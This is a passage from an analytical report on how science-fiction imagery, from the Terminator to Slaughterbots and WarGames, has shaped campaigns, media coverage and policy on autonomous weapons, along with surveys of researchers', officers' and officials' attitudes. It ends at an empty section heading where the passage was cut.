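She found that most of the fictional imagery came from the media and that campaigners tended to avoid it. Her references only partly support this. A Wall Street Journal blog post about the first expert meeting in Geneva, in May 2014, had the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", a reference to the subtitle of the second Terminator film. But Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, published a post that February called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and in May she wrote for Human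 Rights Watch that science fiction might become reality. At the London launch in 2013, a friendly-looking humanoid robot walked across Parliament Square handing out stickers. Campaigners did sometimes use fiction, then, though they seem to have preferred cheerful or topical references over images of metal skulls.

Unlike a survey, observation let Carpenter see what people did as well as what they said about it. The interviews are weaker evidence because critics were already accusing the campaign of scaremongering by 2013, so campaigners knew which answer would make them look serious. Carpenter also wasn't a complete outsider, since she had advised Article 36 at the 2014 meeting.

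Carpenter's most original finding is that jokes about films made it easier for opponents to talk to each other. She had described an example in *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Tom Malinowski, who had been Washington director of Human Rights Watch, was arguing on the legal blog Lawfare with Benjamin Wittes, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman. Malinowski thought the burden of proof should fall on the governments and companies that wanted autonomous weapons, while the other three did not want to rule out weapons that might spare civilians. In January 2013 he answered them with a satirical video based on the Terminator, made in a personal capacity. Carpenter suggested that such silliness makes an ugly argument less hostile by reminding people who disagree about life and death that they are all nerds.

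Carpenter had trouble fitting the video into existing theory. The political scientists Daniel Nexon and Iver Neumann had proposed four effects that popular culture can have. It can fill gaps in decision-makers' knowledge of a subject ("determining"), give people general knowledge that they apply to politics ("informing"), give a policy added force through metaphor ("enabling"), or make an idea seem familiar before anyone proposes it ("naturalizing"). Carpenter asked how a researcher could tell these effects apart. She thought an informing effect might show in how a speaker frames an argument, and an enabling effect in whether the audience responds, but she could not see how to separate enabling from naturalizing.

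Fiction can also hinder a norm. Officials who associate autonomous weapons with films can dismiss the subject as fantasy, and campaigners then have to spend time showing that the weapons are real. McNeal had accused the campaign of profiting from fear of killer robots, but in Carpenter's account the association with fiction was partly a handicap, which would explain why campaigners were wary of it.

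### The case for and against the name

"Killer robots" was an odd name to choose if campaigners wanted to keep their distance from films. Human Rights Watch used the phrase in the subtitle of *Losing Humanity*, and a post on Duck of Minerva credited the report with clarifying the issue. Before then, critics of autonomous weapons had often failed to distinguish them from remote-controlled drones. Their arguments had also varied widely, including that robots couldn't tell civilians from soldiers and that they could make wars more likely. "Killer robot" at least suggests a machine that kills on its own, unlike a Reaper drone, which is operated by a human crew.

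The name "killer robots" is also shorter and easier to remember than "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The German political scientists Rosert and Sauer, who had urged campaigners in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* to change their main argument, accepted in a later article that the name conveys a powerful threat and does well with the media and the public. But they called it a double-edged sword because it makes the subject feel like science fiction and encourages the belief that the weapons don't exist yet. Governments that oppose a ban can then dismiss the Geneva talks as speculation about the future.

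Hardly anyone who hears "killer robot" will think of a small aeroplane like the Harpy, so a government could promise never to build killer robots, keep its Harpies and see no contradiction. Rosert and Sauer thought the talks had become less futuristic once diplomats stopped debating whether machines could have free will and asked which functions a person controls.

ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), an essay from an Estonian think tank, takes a more relaxed view. It recommends science fiction as a common frame of reference for experts, officials and the public, and objects mainly to the narrow choice of films. In every conversation the author had had about drones or robots, someone mentioned science fiction, usually the Terminator. The essay also quotes Scharre, who wondered in his book *Army of None*, without claiming to know, whether people would fear autonomous weapons if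 James Cameron had not made the Terminator films.

The effect of the campaign's name on diplomats is largely guesswork, because nobody can rerun the campaign under another name. Enough governments are now open to a treaty to show that ridicule did not defeat the campaign, but a plainer name might have done as well or better. The complaint that the weapons belong to a distant future has probably lost force, since the Russian and American objections at the 2026 conference did not depend on the weapons being imaginary.

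### Lessons from lasers and landmines

In their criticism of the campaign against autonomous weapons, Rosert and Sauer compared it with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. They thought it was copying methods that had worked for very different weapons.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None |
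| What makes the weapon recognisable | A laser built to blind | A buried explosive | Little, because makers can add autonomy to almost any weapon |
| Main source of pressure | Expert meetings and a few governments | Mass campaign with victims' photographs and hospital data | Mass campaign, largely online |
| Result | CCW protocol, 1995 | Separate treaty, 1997 | CCW mandate in 2026 to draft an instrument of undecided legal form |

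The history of laser weapons is the most relevant to science fiction. When governments first discussed them in the 1970s, diplomats classed them as "future weapons", and they seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already burned people. As the technology advanced, advocates of a ban stopped talking about the future and talked about blindness, which everyone can imagine, and about soldiers who would never see again and could not easily find work. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and relied on persuading governments in private instead of shaming them in public. The United States went from opposing the ban to being one of its leading supporters. Governments seem willing to ban a future weapon if they recognise the injury it would cause. They can apparently do so without a famous campaign, which weakens the argument that autonomous weapons needed a catchy name.

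Landmine campaigners had pictures of the injured, figures from field hospitals, and Princess Diana's support. They could centre their case on the victims' suffering, and many disarmament groups still think of their work this way. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quotes Hine-Wai Loose of Control Arms, who calls it a moral obligation to let people in the worst situations know that someone is trying to stop what is happening to them. In 2013, opponents of autonomous weapons had no victims to point to. A victim of an autonomous drone may also have the same wounds as a victim of a piloted one.

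Among their three recommendations, Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to put less weight on the claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, since better technology could make it untrue, and more on human dignity, which they expected to provoke a visceral public reaction. The surveys support moving away from the first argument more than they support relying on dignity. Most Americans surveyed by the Prague researchers did not consider being killed by a computer especially undignified, and more people seem to agree with the plainer statement that machines should not be allowed to kill.

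They also suggested asking governments to require human control instead of listing forbidden robots. Campaigners were already moving that way, and the wording suits autonomy because any weapon could have it. Finally, they noted that the CCW's rules do not strictly require consensus and proposed that supporters press for majority votes, but the parties have kept to consensus.

Both of the earlier campaigns succeeded, so the comparison cannot show whether failed campaigns had the same features. Rosert and Sauer say they can't rank the features by importance. When they wrote in 2020, only 30 states backed a ban, and they judged that the campaign lacked a critical mass of governments. The campaign has since gained the support of many more governments without changing its name.

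However, Stop Killer Robots has changed its language and now warns of "digital dehumanisation", by which it means turning people into data and then letting machines make decisions that harm them. The phrase moves attention from the machine to its target, and connects weapons with things that already happen to people, such as when a computer denies them a benefit or a police camera misidentifies them. This gives the campaign living people to speak for, which it lacked before. But digital dehumanisation is much harder to illustrate than a robot, so editors may still use pictures of the Terminator.

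### *Slaughterbots*

The best-known attempt to replace the Terminator with something closer to real weapons is also science fiction, a short film called *Slaughterbots*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, released it in November 2017, the day before the UN expert group opened its first meeting. The film warns of swarms of armed micro-drones used for assassinations and terrorist attacks, according to *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), an announcement by Russell's research centre, CHAI.

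The film lasts under eight minutes. It opens like a phone launch, with the head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, on stage demonstrating a tiny drone. The drone recognises a face, flies to the person's head and sets off a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then obtain the drones and commit mass killings. Crowder (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the film hyper-realistic and "deeply creepy", and noted that few films in favour of arms control get hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube.

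The machines in the film work as designed. They don't rebel like Skynet or misunderstand a surrender like ED-209, and they become more dangerous as they get better at recognising faces. Hearing that autonomous weapons make fewer errors than soldiers should therefore not reassure someone the film has frightened, because the danger comes from the people who buy them. Bode and colleagues' respondents raised a similar worry about misuse when asked what the familiar stories left out.

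Scharre objected in IEEE Spectrum the following month. In an excerpt that his think tank, CNAS (2017), republished, he called the film "very much science fiction" and wrote that its slick production helped to gloss over leaps of logic. He doubted that governments would mass-produce drones for killing crowds, that there would be no defence against them, and that terrorists could obtain large numbers of them and coordinate an attack. Russell and three colleagues replied point by point, arguing that if arms makers could legally mass-produce such drones, the drones would eventually reach people willing to use them on civilians. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre thanked them for a thoughtful reply and welcomed the exchange. The film had led experts on both sides to say what they expected to happen.

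Much of the disagreement between Scharre and Russell is about what a treaty could do. Scharre argues that a ban would restrain responsible armies but not killers like those in the film, because terrorists do not sign treaties. Russell's side thinks a ban would work mostly by limiting supply, because a small group would find it much harder to build thousands of reliable micro-drones than to buy or steal them. Cheap hobby drones have since become common weapons, which weakens the supply argument for crude devices, but the argument remains stronger for the miniature face-hunting drones in the film.

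It is unclear whether *Slaughterbots* changed viewers' opinions. YouTube views measure attention, and many viewers were probably already worried. Average opposition to autonomous weapons rose slightly between the Ipsos polls before and after the film's release, but it jumped in China and fell in Russia, and one English-language video is unlikely to explain that pattern.

The institute made a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in time for the CCW's review conference in December 2021. Its title imitates a line of computer code and makes the same point as the phrase "digital dehumanisation", that the program needs no information about its victims except that they are human. The Future of Life Institute's *Special Newsletter Slaughterbots Sequel* (2021) endorsed the ICRC's call for a treaty and asked readers to sign an Amnesty International petition so that their countries would "choose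 humanity, not Slaughterbots". The organisers also invited an ICRC representative to a panel discussion of the film. The conference gave the expert group only a weak mandate, so although the film may have had some effect, it clearly wasn't decisive.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the most famous story of a film influencing a leader in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. He writes that Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, thinks he has found a new game, and nearly starts a nuclear war.

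The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security team and sixteen members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union and a new missile. He retold the plot at length while some of the legislators tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of studies and meetings followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

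New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film's influence on Reagan one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. It looks like what Nexon and Neumann call a determining effect, in which a president who knew little about computers took his idea of the danger from a film. Kaplan's account complicates this, because it describes many people who worried about the problem long before Reagan did.

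Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1967 that anyone who got into one part of a computer network could roam through the rest. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes how Gerald Ford's administration directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to help protect private networks from Soviet interception. Around the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, the NSA set up a centre to test the security of military computers. Vessey could answer quickly because his staff sent the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA and knew how deeply the two superpowers had got into each other's communications.

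Latham also drafted the directive, which set up a committee chaired by whoever held his post and gave the NSA broad authority. Kaplan writes that this authority covered all computer networks in the country, while *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, by the privacy group EPIC, says it covered only government systems holding "sensitive but unclassified" information. Congress thought the authority went too far, and Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, wrote a law that removed much of it.

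The film itself owed its central idea to expert advice. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, were not sure that a military computer would accept calls from outside, so they asked Ware, who told them that some officers at NORAD left a line open so they could work from home. The president therefore learned from the film what Ware, a government adviser, had been saying for sixteen years.

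Kaplan's story is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question and that the question started a review, but much weaker evidence that there would have been no directive without the film. Soviet spying and the spread of office computers were also creating pressure for one, and officials like Latham had a policy ready. The film probably affected when the White House acted more than what it did.

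*WarGames* also has a plot about autonomous weapons, but that plot seems to have had no similar effect on policy. In the film, the military hands control of its missiles to a computer because some officers refused to turn their keys during a drill, and the computer then can't tell a game from a war. The question Kaplan reports was about the film's break-in, and the directive dealt with computer break-ins. Viewers can take different warnings from the same film, and officials are more likely to act on a warning that someone has already set out in a memo.

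### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

There is weaker evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden, who signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report from that day, describes him watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. The source was Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden and said that if Biden hadn't been concerned about AI already, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

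Reed was joking a little, and he took for granted that Biden was already worried before he saw the film. That fits the dates, since Biden was discussing AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June 2023 and the film did not open until July. Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar point at the signing, where she recalled meetings that she and Biden had convened before generative AI captured the world's attention, according to the official transcript of Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023).

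Biden also faced plenty of other pressure to act on AI. His science advisers and his Cabinet had each discussed it at two meetings, and he thought the government had acted too late on social media. Labour and civil rights groups wanted action against discrimination. The European Union was finishing its own law, and Britain was about to hold a summit on AI safety. *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare, 2023) presents the order as a response to growing public anxiety after the release of ChatGPT and similar programs.

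The order's contents also have little to do with the Entity. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, told a federal agency to write testing standards, and asked for guidance on labelling AI-generated material. Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's interest in labelling to fake pictures of himself and his dog, and to software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. He talked about such fakes at the ceremony too. According to The Independent's *Why Biden is so concerned about AI*, he said he had watched one of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?"

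The evidence that a film influenced policy is stronger for Reagan, whose question led to an answer and a chain of memos, than for Biden, where it rests on an aide's remark about a weekend. The film at most reinforced what Biden already thought. Biden's order is also a poor example of fiction producing rules on weapons because it was mainly about civilian AI, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

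### The "Terminator Conundrum"

Military officers also mention films, and not always to make a technology sound harmless. According to the ICDS essay, Air Chief Marshal Sir Andrew Pulford, then head of the Royal Air Force, said that a world like that of the second Terminator film was "undoubtedly coming". The essay also cites Barack Obama's remark about sometimes dreaming of sending Iron Man on counterterrorism missions.

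General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2015 to 2019, used the Terminator more deliberately than any other officer. In a talk at the Brookings Institution in January 2016, reported for the Pentagon in Garamone's *Vice Chairman*, he gave the name "Terminator Conundrum" to the question of what happens when artificial intelligence runs a machine that can kill. "How are we going to know what is in that vehicle's mind?" he asked. He wanted the public to discuss the conundrum before the technology arrived.

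His host, Michael O'Hanlon, pointed out that some sea mines and submunitions already choose when to explode. Selva answered that people had written the mine's code and set the conditions for it to detonate. The crew of a Harpy could say the same about their weapon. Using the Terminator as the example of an autonomous weapon made the ones already in the arsenal look like ordinary equipment. Rosert and Sauer worried that the name "killer robots" would let governments create this impression, but Selva created it by bringing up the Terminator himself.

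He repeated the theme at another Washington think tank that August. The Pentagon's news service treated the speech as a warning, opening its story (Garamone, 2016) by suggesting that the idea behind the Terminator films might not be so far-fetched. *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016), on Military.com, treated it as a reassurance that humans would always be part of the equation. At Georgetown University, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET, he compared general AI to the T-1000, the shape-shifting assassin of the second film, and said the military wasn't interested in it. The military wanted narrow AI that learns a specific task, though finding a radar and diving at it would count as one.

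Selva also used the fear to argue for a restriction. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Gary Peters asked him about the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which was due to expire, and warned that enemies would not hold back. Causes' *U.S. Military vs. Out-of-Control Killer Robots* reports that Selva wanted to keep the ethical rules of war in place to avoid unleashing "a set of robots that we don't know how to control". The same page says that the directive requires a person to make the final decision to kill. The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard that leaves room for a weapon like the Harpy. A listener could easily have thought that American rules were stricter than they were.

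Selva's film references are better evidence of what he expected the public to fear than of where his own views came from. He chose and explained them, and he was speaking to audiences who would enjoy them.

### What happened to "Star Wars"

Long before anyone campaigned against killer robots, a US missile defence programme became known by the name of a film. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The next day Senator Edward Kennedy attacked his "reckless 'Star Wars' schemes", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars*. The label stuck even after the government named the programme the Strategic Defense Initiative. Critics had already applied it to other Pentagon space projects, according to *Where do we get 'Star Wars?'* (Lang, 2007), an article by an army historian.

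The White House disliked the "Star Wars" label. In September 1985 Patrick Buchanan, the communications director, sent Reagan some lines that Clare Boothe Luce, a former congresswoman and ambassador, had telephoned in to counter the "demonizing" of the programme. Buchanan's *Memorandum From the Assistant to the President and Director of Communications* (1985) repeats the label in order to reject it, having the president say that he wants no Star Wars, hot wars or cold wars, only a "Space Shield". It also suggests "Strategic Space Shield" as a better name.

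Kennedy's joke did not end the programme, which Congress kept funding for years, and some people think the name helped. History Today's *Ronald Reagan and Star Wars* describes the popularity of the film, in which the heroes win, as timely for Reagan. The ICDS essay goes further and says that science fiction writers who advised Reagan inspired the programme itself. Some writers did lobby for missile defence, but so did the physicist Edward Teller, and the Joint Chiefs had recommended looking into it a few weeks before the speech.

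Anette Stimmer, a researcher at Oxford, used the "Star Wars" nickname for the Strategic Defense Initiative to study how references to popular culture affect policy debates. Earlier scholars had argued that such a reference can disable a policy, for instance by making it look absurd, or enable it by making it appealing. *Star Wars or Strategic Defense Initiative* adds a neutralizing effect. When enough people use the reference, it becomes a descriptive shorthand and no longer favours either side. A senator used "Star Wars" to mock the programme in 1983, but a few years later a reporter could use the name simply because readers knew what it meant.

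"Killer robots" may be going the same way. Arab News, CNA and NPR all used it in headlines about the November 2026 conference, mostly to identify the subject of the talks. The diplomats' drafts used "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and Løvold, who wanted a treaty, wrote of "AI weapons". At least in these few texts, the media still favored the vivid term more than advocates did, as Carpenter had noticed. All of them used a label, which is the mildest form of science fiction framing.

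Both sides in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier that year used its own distinct terms, speaking of "fully autonomous weapons", human judgement and the limits a company may set on its customers. In the Terminator films, the military owns the computer that turns against it, so the films offer no obvious counterpart to a weapon built around a commercial chatbot.

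## What officials and experts think, and whether the public moves them

General Selva talked about the Terminator because he expected his audiences to know it. No experiment appears to have tested whether such references change what generals, legislators or engineers themselves want. Since 2019, researchers have surveyed engineers, local officials and officers about military AI, but without varying a label, showing a picture from a film or asking what people had watched. Their surveys do show how far people closer to the decisions share the public's dislike of autonomous weapons. Other experiments, mostly about nuclear weapons and the use of force, have tested whether officials change their minds when they learn what the public wants.

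### Engineers and local officials

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, run in September and October 2019, of 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents rated how much they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on military uses of AI, from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Work on lethal autonomous weapons averaged -1.3, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies -0.3 and military logistics 0.5. Some respondents were strongly opposed to work on the weapons (58%) and on logistics (6%).

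Three-quarters of opponents said they would avoid working on the weapons themselves if their own organisation took on such work, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. That 42% made up 31% of all the researchers, which implies that about 74% opposed the work to some degree. In 2013, Carpenter found that 55% of the American public opposed using the weapons in war, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the researchers were asked about working on them.

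Researchers in the United States also trusted the American military much less than the public did, rating it 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the public's 1.56. This distrust may explain some of their hostility to the weapons, but not all of it, since they mildly supported logistics work for the same military.

Researchers who say in a survey that they would resign don't have to follow through. Only 17% of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and those who did were more likely than the rest to work at universities, where an employer is less likely to ask them to build a weapon. Still, engineers had already shown that they could affect military work without help from the wider public. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew its contract.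 In the survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision. The survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers think now.

Elected and appointed officials were less hostile. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 American local officials in October 2020 about nine uses of AI. Supporters of using AI to watch military targets outnumbered opponents by 38 percentage points. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 12 points for the "use of military force" and by 32 points for prison sentencing. The phrase "use of military force" doesn't specify what the AI would do, so some respondents may have pictured software that advises a commander and others a machine that attacks by itself.

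Officials who used AI more in their own lives were more supportive of it in five of the nine areas, including military surveillance, but not significantly more supportive of its use for military force. Familiarity with AI may reassure people about its abilities without persuading them that it should help to kill. These officials mostly deal with matters such as policing and emergency calls and have no say in treaties, so their views are at best a rough guide to those of ministers.

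### Officers and cadets

Evidence that soldiers reject autonomous weapons would help campaigners, partly because the public listens to soldiers. In a survey experiment in four countries, people were more supportive of a military operation if they believed the troops favoured it. Carpenter's 2013 survey seemed to show that soldiers reject the weapons, since 73% of active-duty respondents disapproved of them, but it probably included very few active-duty troops. According to Duck of Minerva, YouGov matched the sample to the population on military status, so it presumably didn't recruit extra troops. If the responses weren't weighted, it would take at least 26 active-duty respondents to produce both the 73% and the 65% who strongly disapproved. Even with 26, the margin of error would be about 17 points, and the true figure could be close to the 55% who disapproved in the whole sample.

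Veterans are a somewhat better guide, because a sample of 1,000 Americans would have included roughly 90 of them. According to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'*, 63% of veterans were opposed, as were 62% of people with family in the military. The margin of error for veterans is about 10 points, so they may have been no more opposed than anyone else, but they did not appear to be more supportive. Carpenter randomized the wording, so some military respondents would have read the words "killer robots", but far too few to measure any effect on them.

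Ten years later, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran a conjoint experiment with officers studying there and at the Naval War College (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). In the scenarios, the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology and its results, and asked the officers how much they trusted it. The table shows how some of these features affected trust, on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

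| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Control shared with people | -0.09 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Most civilian casualties | 0 to 2 casualties | -0.31 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |

Civilian casualties mattered over three times as much as autonomy, though the worst scenarios involved a very large number of casualties. Officers were especially wary of full autonomy when the technology was for strikes. But they also trusted manually operated technology less than technology with shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Trust in fully autonomous technology averaged 0.59, slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint, although this average covers uses such as gathering intelligence as well as strikes.

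Lushenko emphasizes that officers favoured international oversight, but their average trust in a weapon was almost the same under American regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67). They seem to have wanted some kind of rule, whoever made it. Trusting a regulated weapon also does not imply support for a treaty that bans it.

Officers' trust in the technology did not depend on which other countries had adopted it, even when those countries were China or Russia. Lushenko asked whether officers trusted the technology, not whether they wanted it, so this finding does not necessarily conflict with surveys in which the American public became more supportive of autonomous weapons on hearing that rivals were building them. An officer could doubt that a weapon works and still want one because China has it. One respondent worried that if China had adopted the technology, it might also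 have developed ways to counter it.

Lushenko's 2026 article presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. *Trust but Verify*, his earlier account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, presents them as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield, which fits the scenario better. It also notes that the nearly 100 officers surveyed were chosen because they were easy to reach and did not represent the armed forces. Lushenko, then a serving lieutenant colonel, repeatedly calls autonomous weapons "killer robots" in that account, so at least one officer could use the campaign's phrase and still take the subject seriously.

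Nearly 500 American cadets who answered the same questions in November 2023 were more trusting than the war college officers and more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially if those systems contributed most to the mission. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) notes that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI. The difference also fits the Ipsos polls, in which younger people were less opposed to autonomous weapons. However, cadets differ from senior officers in experience as well as age.

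In May 2025 researchers asked 236 West Point cadets to identify an imaginary target, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, and found some evidence that the cadets were better at judging how far to rely on the algorithm. The experiment did not cover whether a weapon should act alone.

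### Finnish officers in 2023 and 2025

Fewer studies cover officers outside the United States. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt reported on a 2019 survey of Australian cadets' attitudes to working with autonomous weapons. According to *Trust but Verify*, research on Australian and Korean soldiers has been more descriptive than experimental, so it can't show what would change their minds.

For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025, 69% of those they invited. The officers strongly supported giving AI demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved. Most of the 2025 respondents wanted the armed forces to use AI as widely as possible rather than limit it to routine data collection and monitoring. They argued that limits would only give the enemy an advantage,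 because some adversaries would develop other military uses anyway.

The 2023 and 2025 respondents were different people, so individual officers may not have changed their minds between the two surveys. Officers were also told to assume that there was no legal obstacle and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution, which makes their answers much less informative about treaties. Hearing that allies had approved may also have raised support for AI, as news that allies were building autonomous weapons did in DiGiuseppe and colleagues' experiment.

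The officers' condition that people stay involved is also ambiguous. Turunen and Keinonen describe it as a human "on the loop", which usually means someone who supervises a machine and can intervene. But in many comments, officers asked for a human to have the last word on lethal force, which is stricter. A weapon that attacks unless its operator calls it off would meet only the first standard. Treaty negotiators have to choose between such standards, and this survey doesn't show which one most officers would accept.

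As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey of the diplomats who negotiate on autonomous weapons in Geneva. They would be hard to survey because they speak for their governments and may not want to give personal opinions.

### What officials do when they learn what the public wants

Public opinion can affect policy in two main ways. Officials may respond to it, or voters may choose leaders who already agree with them. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo studied both in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*. They described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and randomly varied what they said about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force if they read that the public favoured it, and they expected heavy political consequences for going against the public. In a second experiment, Israeli and American citizens gave security policy about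 as much weight as economic policy when choosing between parties or candidates.

Military officers are not elected, but public opinion may still influence their advice. In *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) found that officers were more likely to recommend force to civilian leaders when the public supported it. He argues that unelected officials may have institutional incentives to agree with the public, and may also believe that advisers in a democracy should consider public opinion.

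Michal Smetana and colleagues tested the same idea with nuclear weapons. They gave British parliamentarians and British and American government employees three scenarios, and varied how strongly the public supported a nuclear strike. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises the results:

| Scenario | Effect of public support |
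|---|---|
| A nuclear strike after an Iranian chemical attack | Participants were significantly more likely to endorse a strike and to expect their country to carry one out |
| Retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike | Affected British government employees, but had no significant effect on American ones or on British parliamentarians |
| A nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan | All groups found India's nuclear threats more credible |

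Public opinion may matter most when officials are unsure what to do. A first nuclear strike on a country without nuclear weapons would be an enormous step, and public support could make it seem more defensible. After a North Korean nuclear attack, many officials may have already made up their minds about retaliation. Samples of legislators also tend to be small, so the researchers could have missed a real effect on parliamentarians in the North Korean scenario.

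Together, the three studies make it plausible that officials would pay attention to public opposition to autonomous weapons. Parliamentarians, officers and government employees all responded to public opinion on questions of life and death, where one might expect them to rely on their own judgement.

The effect is probably weaker in treaty talks than in these scenarios. A nuclear crisis would dominate the news, and a leader who ignored the public could lose votes at the next election, but most voters would probably never learn that their government had asked for a weaker verb in a draft protocol. The researchers also told every participant what the public thought, whereas a diplomat may never see a poll on autonomous weapons.

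The clearest effects in these studies were that public support made officials more willing to use force. Campaigners hope that public opposition will make governments give up a weapon. That may be harder, because an official who agrees to give up a weapon can be blamed if an enemy later uses it.

Researchers who study nuclear weapons often hope that leaders will restrain the public, rather than the reverse. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, notes that public support for nuclear use is alarmingly high and easy to change, so avoiding nuclear use may depend on elite restraint. Logan attributes the gap between elites and the public partly to the public knowing little about the subject and giving it low priority. *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* examined similar gaps between German citizens and parliamentarians over NATO's nuclear sharing, under which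 American nuclear bombs are based in Europe.

More knowledge would not necessarily make people more supportive of autonomous weapons. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, educated and well-informed Americans were among the most opposed. Officials who favour the weapons may therefore differ from the public more in their responsibilities than in their knowledge.

Officials can also justify ignoring polls on autonomous weapons by saying that respondents were thinking of the Terminator, an excuse they would not have for polls on nuclear weapons. Science fiction could then weaken the public's influence even if it has no effect on public opinion. Researchers could test this by telling legislators that most voters oppose autonomous weapons, and telling half of them that the pollster had called the weapons "killer robots". If that half gave the poll less weight, the campaign's name would have a drawback that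 surveys of the public cannot show.

### When opinion changed policy on new weapons

Many political scientists once doubted that voters had much influence on security policy. Political scientist Gabriel Almond and columnist Walter Lippmann thought public opinion on foreign affairs too volatile and incoherent to be a good basis for policy, and later scholars often added that it had little effect. Singer (2024) answers them in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security*, with cases in which public opinion affected policy on new technology.

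After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, public alarm pushed American leaders into a space race they had wanted to avoid and helped bring about the military research agency now called DARPA. Around the same time, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Singer writes that Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both proposed larger defence budgets than the military required, largely because of public pressure to close this "missile gap". In the 1930s, by contrast, British leaders who wanted stronger defences against German bombers faced a public wary of the cost.

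The missile gap is a weaker example than it first appears, because the United States was ahead. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap as a senator, so he helped create the pressure he later faced as president. Singer was also looking for cases in which public opinion mattered, and a list of such cases can't show how often governments ignored it.

None of these cases involved a public asking its government to give up a weapon because using it would be wrong. Americans wanted to catch up with a rival, and the British wanted to save money. The campaign against landmines is a closer parallel, but its campaigners had photographs of people maimed by landmines.

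Singer argues that the public has more influence over new technologies when people discuss them widely and encounter them in their own lives. His main example is TikTok, whose young users can vote against politicians who want to ban it. Nuclear weapons were remote from daily life, but 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb by 1946. In most countries, autonomous weapons are neither part of daily life nor a leading topic of conversation. Even while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was in the headlines, most Americans polled by ITIF had heard little or nothing about it.

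People with a personal stake in a technology may oppose restrictions on it. When the British government considered reversing the sale of a semiconductor factory in Newport to a Chinese-owned firm, the local MP, Ruth Jones, objected that this would threaten about 600 of her constituents. A legislator whose district makes drones could have a similar reason to oppose a ban, even if most of the country supported one.

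### National opinion and national positions

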